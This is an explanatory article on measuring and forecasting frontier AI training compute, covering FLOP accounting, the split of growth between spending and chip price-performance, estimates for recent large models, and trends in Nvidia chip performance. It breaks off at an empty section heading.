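# Forecasting frontier AI training compute when hardware gains slow and spending drives growth

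## What is training compute, and what makes it grow?

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Models with more training compute have generally performed better, so forecasts of AI progress often start from forecasts of compute. Investors and electricity suppliers also need to estimate how much computing capacity developers will want, and some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP.

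The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI (updated 5 November 2026). The performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown much more slowly, by about 49% a year since 2023. Developers have covered most of the difference by spending more. Extending the trend into the 2030s therefore requires assumptions about budgets as well as technology.

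### FLOP and training runs

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns input text into output. A training run sets these parameters. The computer passes text through the model (the forward pass), measures the error in the output, works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to that error (the backward pass), and adjusts the parameters slightly. It repeats this over a huge number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

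Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a simple way to count the work. The forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as much. For most language models this gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on one pass through 2 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A second pass through the same tokens would double the compute.

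FLOP is an amount of computation, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour, but the similar abbreviations often cause confusion.

Epoch AI puts the training compute of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and that of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, at 3.1 × 10^23. The largest run with a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, roughly a billion times AlexNet's total.

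A model's training compute depends on which work is counted. Most trend figures cover only the final training run and leave out the experiments and failed attempts before it. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as the final run. Sources also differ on how to count fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, puts fine-tuning in a separate column, while California's SB 53 includes it, along with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

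"Frontier model" has two meanings. The same California law uses the term for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a fixed threshold that more models pass as compute grows. Trend studies instead rank models by training compute. Cottier and colleagues studied models that were among the ten largest when they came out, while the Epoch dashboard follows the top five. A ranking is better for measuring growth because it keeps tracking the largest models as compute increases.

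### Price-performance

Price-performance is the computing power that one dollar buys, and it can improve even as chips get more expensive. Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

A chip's price buys a computing speed, measured in FLOP/s, but a training run requires a total number of FLOP. That total depends on how long the chip runs and what share of its peak speed it reaches. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. If it ran for four years at 40% of that peak, it would perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1.5 × 10^18 for each dollar of its price. Including the cost of servers, networking and electricity would lower the FLOP per dollar. FLOP per dollar can rise even when chips do not improve, for instance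 if developers keep them busier.

### Converting growth rates

Authors quote growth in three forms. If a quantity multiplies by *g* each year, then:

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ *g*

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so dividing one by the first result gives the number of years a tenfold increase takes. The table applies this to the rates on Epoch's dashboard.

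| Quantity | Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 1.4 years |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 0.54 | 6.6 months | 1.8 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |

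When two quantities multiply, their orders of magnitude add, but their doubling times do not. Percentage increases also differ from growth factors. Growth of 49% a year is a factor of 1.49, while fivefold growth is an increase of 400%.

### Three ways to factor training compute

There are three common ways to write training compute as a product of factors, and each highlights a different limit on growth.

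The simplest works through money:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

Measuring training runs in dollars lets a forecaster compare them with company revenues and ask who could pay for the next one. The forecaster has to decide which costs to count. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $800 million to acquire, but that the training run cost only about $40 million. The smaller figure is an amortised cost, which covers energy and the value the hardware lost during the run. The chips remained available for other work afterwards. Amortised cost is suited to studying the economics of a model, while the purchase price helps show who can raise the capital. Either can be used to measure growth, as long as the same one is used throughout.

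A second factoring describes the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. In large runs it is typically 30 to 50%, because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and developers cannot split every task evenly among thousands of processors. Epoch's guide gives the example of iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's ImageGPT that took about 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia V100s. Each V100 can perform 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

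Epoch AI has also used this factoring to break down growth. In a sample of 63 frontier models since 2018, the number of chips per run grew 1.69× a year, training time 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Utilisation may also have risen gradually, but Epoch left it out because only 22 models had usable data. The three rates multiply to about 3.6×, less than the 4.2× Epoch measured directly, because different models are missing different data.

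The hardware factoring shows a limit on growth from longer training runs that a budget figure does not. If runs started at 100 days and lengthened 1.53× a year, they would last a full year after about three years. Developers are unlikely to let runs go much beyond that while better chips keep arriving, so longer training must eventually add less to compute growth, however much money is available.

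The last factoring starts from the factories:

training compute = performance per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share used in one run × training time

Here "performance" means speed actually achieved; otherwise, utilisation must be included as a further factor. Prices are not a factor. If Nvidia cut its profit margin, a dollar would buy more FLOP, but the world's factories would make no more chips than before. A single developer with a fixed budget could use more compute, but for the industry as a whole, the cut would only change who gets the chips until manufacturers expand.

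*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projected growth in this way through the end of 2027. Performance per unit of area would rise 1.35× a year and the area produced 1.65×, so the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about 2.25× a year. The leading company's share of that stock would grow 1.5× a year, from 5–10% to 15–20%, giving the company about 3.4× more compute each year. A single training run uses only part of a company's compute, so the share in the formula is the company's share of the world's compute multiplied by the run's share of the company's compute. Neither share can exceed 100%. A company with 20% of the world's AI compute, growing its share 1.5× a year, would own all of it in four years.

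The factorings divide the same total differently, so similar-sounding shares from different factorings are not comparable. The H100 costs six times as much as the P100 and does roughly a hundred times the work. The hardware factoring counts that whole hundredfold gain as better chips, while the money factoring counts a factor of six as spending and only the remaining factor of seventeen as price-performance. Longer training runs also count as spending in the money factoring, since they use the chips for longer.

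### How much of the growth is spending?

Two figures from Epoch's dashboard are enough for an estimate. Training compute grows 5× a year and the cost of training grows 3.5×. Compute is cost times FLOP per dollar, so FLOP per dollar must be growing 5 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.43× a year. Spending's share of the growth is then:

log 3.5 ÷ log 5 = 0.544 ÷ 0.699 ≈ 78%

Price-performance supplies the other 22%. In doublings, compute doubles about 2.3 times a year, and spending accounts for 1.8 of those doublings.

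Logarithms give a single figure for spending's share of compute growth, whereas with ordinary subtraction the share depends on which factor is counted first. If compute grows from one unit to five in a year, the increase is four units. Counting spending first takes the total from 1 to 3.5, so spending accounts for 2.5 of the four units, or 63%. If price-performance is counted first, it takes the total from 1 to 1.43, and spending accounts for the remaining 3.57 units, or 89%. The data give no reason to prefer either order. The gap also widens with time, and over two years spending's share can be anywhere from 47% to 96%. With logarithms the share is 78% in either order and over any number of years, because steady growth multiplies a quantity and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

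Comparing individual models gives much the same result. Epoch AI's table of training costs, in 2023 dollars, lists GPT-3 at $2 million and Grok 4 at $500 million. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute rose about 1,600-fold and cost rose 250-fold, so FLOP per dollar rose about 6.5-fold in five years, or 1.44× a year. Spending's share of the growth is therefore 75%. The costs are heavily rounded, so the close match is partly luck.

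The 78% is a rough estimate. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for compute growth runs from 4× to 6× a year. If cost growth is held at 3.5× a year, spending's share would be 90% at the low end of that interval and 70% at the high end. Older data imply a lower share of about 59%, which is still more than half. Cottier and colleagues found that training costs grew 2.4× a year from 2016, and Epoch's longer series has compute growing 4.4× a year since 2010, so the 59% compares periods that don't match.

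The 1.43× is also a residual, the growth that remains after taking out cost, so it includes changes in utilisation, networking and energy costs as well as better chips. The dashboard's 1.49× for chips is close but measures something narrower, since Epoch AI calculated it from the peak performance and inflation-adjusted purchase price of the chips sold each quarter. The split between cost and the residual is an accounting one, and the two parts are probably not independent, because cheaper computation is one reason companies buy more of it.

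Still, growth in training compute depends heavily on budgets. If spending on each run levelled off while FLOP per dollar kept rising 1.43× a year, the doubling time of training compute would go from about five months to almost two years. After five years, compute would be up about sixfold, compared with more than 3,000-fold on the present trend. The historical curve doesn't reveal this dependence, because multiplying two steady growth rates produces a curve as smooth as either one alone. A forecast therefore has to estimate how long spending and FLOP per dollar can each keep growing.

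## How fast has frontier training compute grown, and how well is it known?

Epoch AI's trend line for the training compute of the top five language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, or roughly fivefold a year. Few of the underlying figures are exact, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training compute of their leading models and outsiders have to estimate it from hardware, costs or test scores. Errors in these estimates have a fairly small effect on the average growth rate since 2020. Growth over the past year or two is much less certain, and estimates of it depend heavily on which models are included.

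### How Epoch AI measures the trend

The method comes from a 2024 study by Epoch AI, *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4–5x per Year*. Epoch started with 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024 for which it had a compute estimate. A model counted as notable if it set a record on a recognised benchmark, appeared in a paper with more than 1,000 citations, had historical importance or went into a widely used product. Epoch then kept the models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, including those that larger models later overtook.

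Epoch then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

log₁₀ (training compute) = *a* + *b* × time in years

The yearly growth factor is 10 to the power *b*. For frontier models over the whole period, it was 5.3×, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.9× to 5.7×. Epoch calculated the interval by drawing random samples from its list of models, allowing repeats, and refitting the line to each sample. The interval therefore reflects how much the result depends on which models are in the list, but not errors that push many estimates in the same direction or the choice of what to call a frontier model.

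The choice of which models count as frontier can change the growth estimate by more than the interval suggests. Any cut-off from the top five to the top twenty models gives between 5.15× and 5.44×, but Epoch's earlier definition, which selected models well above the average for their two-year window, gives only 3.7× on the same data.

Lines with a bend or a jump around 2018 also fit the frontier better than a single straight line in essentially all of Epoch's resampled datasets, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. Growth after the bend was 4.2× a year (3.6× to 4.9×). Epoch tentatively suggests that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until runs of about 10^22 FLOP began to require large dedicated clusters.

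The 4.2× growth rate leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from DeepMind that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them makes earlier growth look faster and lowers the later rate to 3.3×. The much steeper trend that OpenAI published in 2018 ended with AlphaGo Zero.

Language models started small, and the training compute of notable ones grew 9.5× a year between June 2017 and May 2024 as they caught up with the largest systems in other fields. For the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about 5.0× a year after mid-2020, with an interval of 3.1× to 7.3×. Epoch's current estimate of 5× a year continues this series with more data and has a narrower interval of 4× to 6×.

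To check its growth rates, Epoch extended lines from GPT-3, released in May 2020, at 4× and 5× a year. By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the lines reach 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25. Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, also fell between the lines. Both models were in the data that produced the growth rates, which weakens the test. With only the data from before GPT-3, Epoch would have found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. Those rates put GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a ninefold range.

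### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI divides the growth into more chips (1.69× a year, range 1.50× to 1.91×), longer runs (1.53×, range 1.37× to 1.71×) and faster chips (1.41×, range 1.36× to 1.48×). The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The first two overlap, so the data do not firmly establish that extra chips contributed more than longer runs.

The contribution of each factor also depends on the sample. Among the top five models, extra chips account for 48% of the growth instead of 40%. Starting the series in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6× a year. In every version, faster chips alone would have produced only a small part of the increase, and longer runs contributed substantially.

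### Estimating what companies do not disclose

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably used at least 10^25 FLOP, and graded its confidence in each estimate. Nine were "high-precision", mostly because the developer had published the number of parameters and tokens. None of the nine came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Ten were "speculative", and for eight of those Epoch gave no figure and judged only that the model was probably above the threshold.

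When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch can infer compute from benchmark scores. It takes models with known compute, fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to the score on each benchmark, and reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

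Benchmark scores also become a less reliable guide to training compute over time. Developers learn to get better results from the same compute, so comparing a new model with older ones overestimates its training compute. Epoch did not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models, which now include most leading ones, do extra computation while answering, so they score higher than their training compute alone would predict.

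Company statements help, but they are often vague. According to a passage on programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch could narrow the model's training compute only to between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

Errors of this size have a limited effect on estimates of a long-term trend. Suppose compute grew 5× a year for six years, and the estimate for the last model was wrong by a factor of 2.2. A growth rate calculated from only the first and last models would be between 4.4× and 5.7× a year. A regression would move less because it uses all the points. Over a single year, the same error could put the estimated growth anywhere from 2.3× to 11×. A change in the trend could therefore continue for some time before it was clear in the data.

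Epoch counts only publicly announced notable models whose compute it can estimate, so it misses very large models that companies keep for internal use. If companies increasingly hold back their biggest models, measured growth will understate actual growth. Estimation errors can also bias the measured level of compute upward, because a model is more likely to make the top five if its compute is overestimated.

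### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's numbered GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Continuing it would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February.

The reason is a change in how developers divide compute between pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. Post-training then improves its behaviour and skills, partly through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training models to reason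 made extra post-training far more valuable. By doing more of it, a developer could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

Epoch gives the example of a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, spending the same $2 million on post-training could give equal results after only $20 million of pretraining. The saving varies by benchmark and Epoch had limited data, but it was large enough for a smaller training run to produce a model that was better at many useful tasks.

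OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, each slower and more expensive on a bigger model, and training data that OpenAI did not yet have. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch was unsure how much this mattered.

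Although the final run was smaller, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. More of that spending went into experiments.

Epoch expected the reduction in compute to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to the total. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

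OpenAI's later figures on prediction error fit this account. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI reported log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 0.902, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, while GPT-4.5 scored 0.876. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and began improving again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. Better algorithms and data also lower the score, so it cannot be converted directly into FLOP. But because the score changed little for almost three years, OpenAI probably did not greatly increase pretraining compute for its main models over that period.

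### The largest runs of 2026

In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has probably overtaken it. Aatish Bhatia's October article for the New York Times, published in Italian by Internazionale as *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), puts Astra at almost 10^27 FLOP. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) attributes that figure to Epoch's estimates, not to OpenAI.

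OpenAI has disclosed that Astra was its largest training run so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the chips as Grace Blackwells, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a run length of 90 to 120 days without naming a source.

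These details allow a rough check. A Blackwell chip of this type has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation:

100,000 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 90 days ≈ 8 × 10^26 FLOP

A run of 120 days would give 1.0 × 10^27. Both figures are close to the published estimate, but Epoch may have used much the same hardware information, in which case the agreement is little extra evidence for the estimate. Utilisation of 30% or 50% would widen the range to between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27.

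Anthropic's figures seem at first to conflict with this. On 4 December 2026 its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many far less, as IT之家 reported. That is under a tenth of the estimate for Astra, even though Anthropic's models compete with OpenAI's. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes post-training, so heavy reinforcement learning on top of a small pretrained model cannot explain the gap.

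The word "most" can explain much of it. McCandlish said the statement covered most of the year's Claude models, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, pointed out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, could therefore have used more. A company may release many models in a year but do only one or two very large training runs.

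Nesov had earlier estimated about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, roughly what 200,000 H100s could do in three months at 40% utilisation using 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs about half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so the same chips would do only about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Two estimates for the same hardware and running time can therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on which number format they are based on.

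After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov lowered his estimates. He now guesses that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models in 16-bit arithmetic, with about half the chip time he had assumed. His working estimate for Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He had expected Anthropic's next very large model to use 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, and now expects 1.5 × 10^27 in 16-bit. These are guesses, and the size of the revision suggests that outsiders know little about the largest runs.

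A model's training compute also depends on which earlier work is counted. A company can train one very large model and use it to generate training data for smaller ones. If the count for a smaller model covers only its own training, it may be below 10^26 FLOP even though the model would not exist without a much larger run. Epoch raised this problem in its article on GPT-5, and Nesov suspects that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 learned partly from Mythos 5. A developer may also continue training an existing model instead of starting again, and outsiders may not know whether a reported total includes the earlier training.

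Anthropic's statement, OpenAI's hardware and the estimate for Astra are therefore compatible, but they weaken one part of Epoch's 2025 argument. Epoch expected growth in training compute to return to its earlier trend once post-training became a large share of the total. Astra fits that prediction, but more than a year later most new Claude models remain below 10^26 FLOP, even with post-training included. Limited hardware probably isn't the reason. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete over 20 GPT-4-sized training runs each month. That comes to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, although Anthropic may not have had a site of that size free for training.

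### The largest run and the typical leading model

The growth rate depends a good deal on which pair of models in the table is compared. The table uses 10^27 FLOP for Astra and 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic's upper figure, for a typical leading model of mid-2026.

| From | To | Increase | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 1,600× | 5.1 | 4.2× |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 3,200× | 6.3 | 3.6× |
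| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 48× | 3.5 | 3.0× |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 2× | 1.2 | 1.8× |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Model at 10^26 FLOP (mid-2026) | 4.8× | 3.3 | 1.6× |

The last row is consistent with Epoch AI's 2025 observation that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. That is growth of at most 1.55× a year, while the largest runs were growing much faster. The largest models were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its competitors on benchmarks. The comparison slightly understates growth in the typical model's compute, because GPT-4 was unusually large for its time.

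Even the largest runs seem to have grown by less than 5× a year recently. Extending Epoch's check from GPT-3 to September 2026 gives about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP at 4× growth a year and 7.5 × 10^27 at 5×. The estimate for Astra is about half the lower figure. That estimate is quite possibly off by a factor of two, and another company may have made a larger run without disclosing it. But Astra's compute would have to be more than seven times the estimate to match growth of 5× a year.

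Epoch's figure can still be right as a measure of growth among the top five as a group. GPT-3 was far ahead of most language models of its time, so any comparison that starts from it understates the group's growth. The trend line rose 10,000-fold, while compute grew 3,200-fold from GPT-3 to Astra. A top-five trend also rises when other companies catch up with the leader, even if the record doesn't change. Catching up can't keep adding to growth for long, because the group can't overtake its largest member.

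The 5× figure is best read as the average annual growth in compute for the largest publicly known training runs since 2020. It is the natural starting point for estimating how large a single run might become and how much money and electricity it would need. But it is a poor guide to the compute used to train a typical leading model, and it may already overstate growth in the largest runs. Over four years, compute grows 625-fold at 5× a year, 81-fold at 3× and less than 7-fold at 1.6×.

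## Is chip performance slowing down?

Chips are improving more slowly by some measures but not by others. Manufacturers now take about three years to double the number of transistors they fit into a given area, up from the two years of Moore's law. But the speed of Nvidia's data centre chips has still doubled about every year and a half, and their performance per dollar has doubled about every two years. Performance per dollar matters most for forecasting training compute, and it shows no clear slowdown so far. It is less certain how much of the gain came from changes that engineers can make only once.

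### Why the measures diverge

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected data on 102 Nvidia data centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. They used each chip's theoretical peak speed and estimated growth rates with the same method Epoch AI used for training compute.

The table gives their growth rates, except in the first row, which compares Nvidia's specifications for the P100 (2016) and the H100 (2022). "16-bit" and "32-bit" are the number of binary digits a chip uses to represent each number. Using fewer digits makes arithmetic faster but less precise.

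| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 26% | 3.0 years |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per chip | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit FLOP/s per chip | 51% | 1.67 years |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per watt (best chip each year) | 55% | 1.57 years |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years |
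| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years |
| Release price | 15% | 5.03 years |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 years |

Speed per chip can grow faster than transistor density because a chip can also get bigger or do more with each transistor. The H100 is about 52 times as fast as the P100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Its transistors are 3.9 times as dense and its area is a third larger, so it has 5.2 times as many transistors. The remaining factor of ten comes from doing more arithmetic per transistor, mostly with circuits designed for AI.

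Performance per dollar has grown more slowly than speed because chips have become more expensive. 16-bit speed has grown 1.62× a year and price 1.15×, so performance per dollar has grown about 1.41× a year. Power has risen less than price, so performance per watt has improved faster than performance per dollar. If that continues, the cost of computing will shift from electricity toward hardware.

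Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from the memory beside it. It depends on the connections between the two, which have improved more slowly than the arithmetic circuits. The ratio of 16-bit arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth has grown 32.5% a year, or almost 17-fold over a decade. Chips therefore spend more time waiting for data unless software reuses each number many times. Training allows a lot of reuse, but utilisation could still fall if the gap keeps widening, and actual performance would then grow more slowly than peak performance.

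The price data are the weakest part of the study. Nvidia often announces no official price for its best chips, and large customers negotiate their own prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the chips out of the per-dollar analysis. They also did not adjust prices for inflation, so performance per dollar appears to grow somewhat more slowly than it would in constant dollars.

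### Why estimates of chip speed differ

Epoch AI found much slower growth in 16-bit speed, 36% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. Its data include manufacturers besides Nvidia and desktop graphics cards. It also counts ordinary circuits separately from tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two, arguing that they compete for space on a chip and that Nvidia can shrink one to make room for the other.

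Combining them is a good way to measure what buyers gained in the past. But the result includes a large jump between 2016 and 2017, when Nvidia added first 16-bit circuits and then tensor cores, which together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. (For older chips without 16-bit circuits, the study uses the 32-bit speed.) Growth of 62% a year comes to roughly 6,100-fold over 18 years. Without the tenfold jump it would be about 610-fold, or 43% a year. This rough correction removes most of the disagreement with Epoch AI. Anyone who uses 62% in a forecast implicitly assumes that Nvidia will find more improvements of that size.

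### Performance per dollar rises in steps

The estimate of 41% growth in performance per dollar weights every chip model equally, regardless of how many Nvidia sold. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year is the growth in an average weighted by how much buyers spent on each chip from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Without the inflation adjustment, Epoch AI's figure is 45%, close to Del Sozzo and colleagues' estimate.

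But growth was uneven, at only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. An existing chip doesn't get faster after its release, and its price may hardly fall. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. So the average improves mainly when buyers switch to a newer chip. In Epoch's quarterly data, Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20% at the end of 2024 to 79% a year later. By the last quarter of 2025 most buyers had switched, and the average rose by only 2 or 3% that quarter.

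Steps like this make a trend fitted over a few years unreliable. Suppose a new generation arrives every two years with 2.25 times the performance per dollar, and all buyers switch immediately. Performance per dollar then grows 50% a year in the long run. A line fitted to two years of data could show anything from no growth to 84% a year, depending on when the switch happened. Three years of data would give between 43% and 57%, but only if each generation came on time.

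Epoch's series covers less than three years and only one large change of generation. It rose by a factor of 2.5 from the first quarter to the last, or 40% a year, while the fitted line gives 49%. Epoch calculated its confidence interval by resampling the quarters, so the interval doesn't measure how much the result would change with a different generation of chips. The series is therefore poor evidence of either a slowdown (growth was 6% a year before mid-2024) or an acceleration (the series then doubled).

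A longer comparison is more informative. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, or about 1.5× a year.

Some of this gain is available only in 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. Chips usually do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, so this measure usually stays the same. But the B300, the processor in the GB300, does about three times as many operations with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. In 16-bit arithmetic, it is only about 130 times as fast as the P100 and has 24 times the performance per dollar, which is growth of about 1.4× a year.

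### Gains that cannot repeat indefinitely

A much faster estimate, known as Huang's law after Nvidia's chief executive, is that chip performance rose 1,000-fold in eight years, or 138% a year. It compares the P100's 16-bit speed with the 4-bit speed of the B200, a Blackwell chip from 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues reject it because it relies on only five chips or chip generations and mixes number formats. Designers cannot keep shortening numbers, so the estimate would be a poor guide to future growth even if it were right about the past.

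Nvidia's figures make it possible to split the 1,000-fold gain into its approximate sources:

| Source | Gain |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 16 bits to 4 | 4× |
| Skipping zeros, in data where half the values are zero | 2× |
| Tensor cores | 4–8× |
| Two pieces of silicon instead of one | 2× |
| Everything else, including denser transistors and higher power | 8–16× |

The range for tensor cores reflects their speedup over the ordinary 16-bit circuits on the same chip, from about 4 times on the 2017 V100 to nearly 8 times on the H100. "Everything else" amounts to only 30% to 41% a year.

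#### Shorter numbers

Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Only four halvings are possible between 16 bits and one, and Nvidia's chips already support the first two. According to Epoch AI, tensor cores using 16-bit numbers are on average about 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit circuits, and 8-bit arithmetic is on average about 13 times as fast. Epoch attributes to tensor cores and the shorter formats about half of the improvement in performance since they appeared.

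Training benefits later than the specifications suggest, because developers need time to make a new format work. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that the two main 16-bit formats were each used in half of new models after about three years and became the default within five. On that pattern, 8-bit training would become standard around 2028. 4-bit training was still hard to keep stable when Epoch published the analysis. Epoch could identify the format for only 272 of 837 models, and leading developers publish little about theirs.

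If developers spread the move from 16 to 8 bits over four years, it would multiply effective speed by about 1.19 each year, then add nothing further. Some of the growth in training compute in the late 2020s may therefore come from this one-time change, which is already under way.

#### Specialised circuits

The first tensor cores multiplied two four-by-four grids of numbers and added a third, performing 64 multiply-add operations per clock cycle. Later versions handled larger grids. Designers can keep enlarging the grids, but they have already made the switch from general-purpose circuits to specialised ones.

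Nvidia has also cut back the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use but AI developers rarely need. The 64-bit speed of its best chips peaked with the H100 in 2022, and the B300 has so few 64-bit units left that removing them would free little more space.

#### Larger packages

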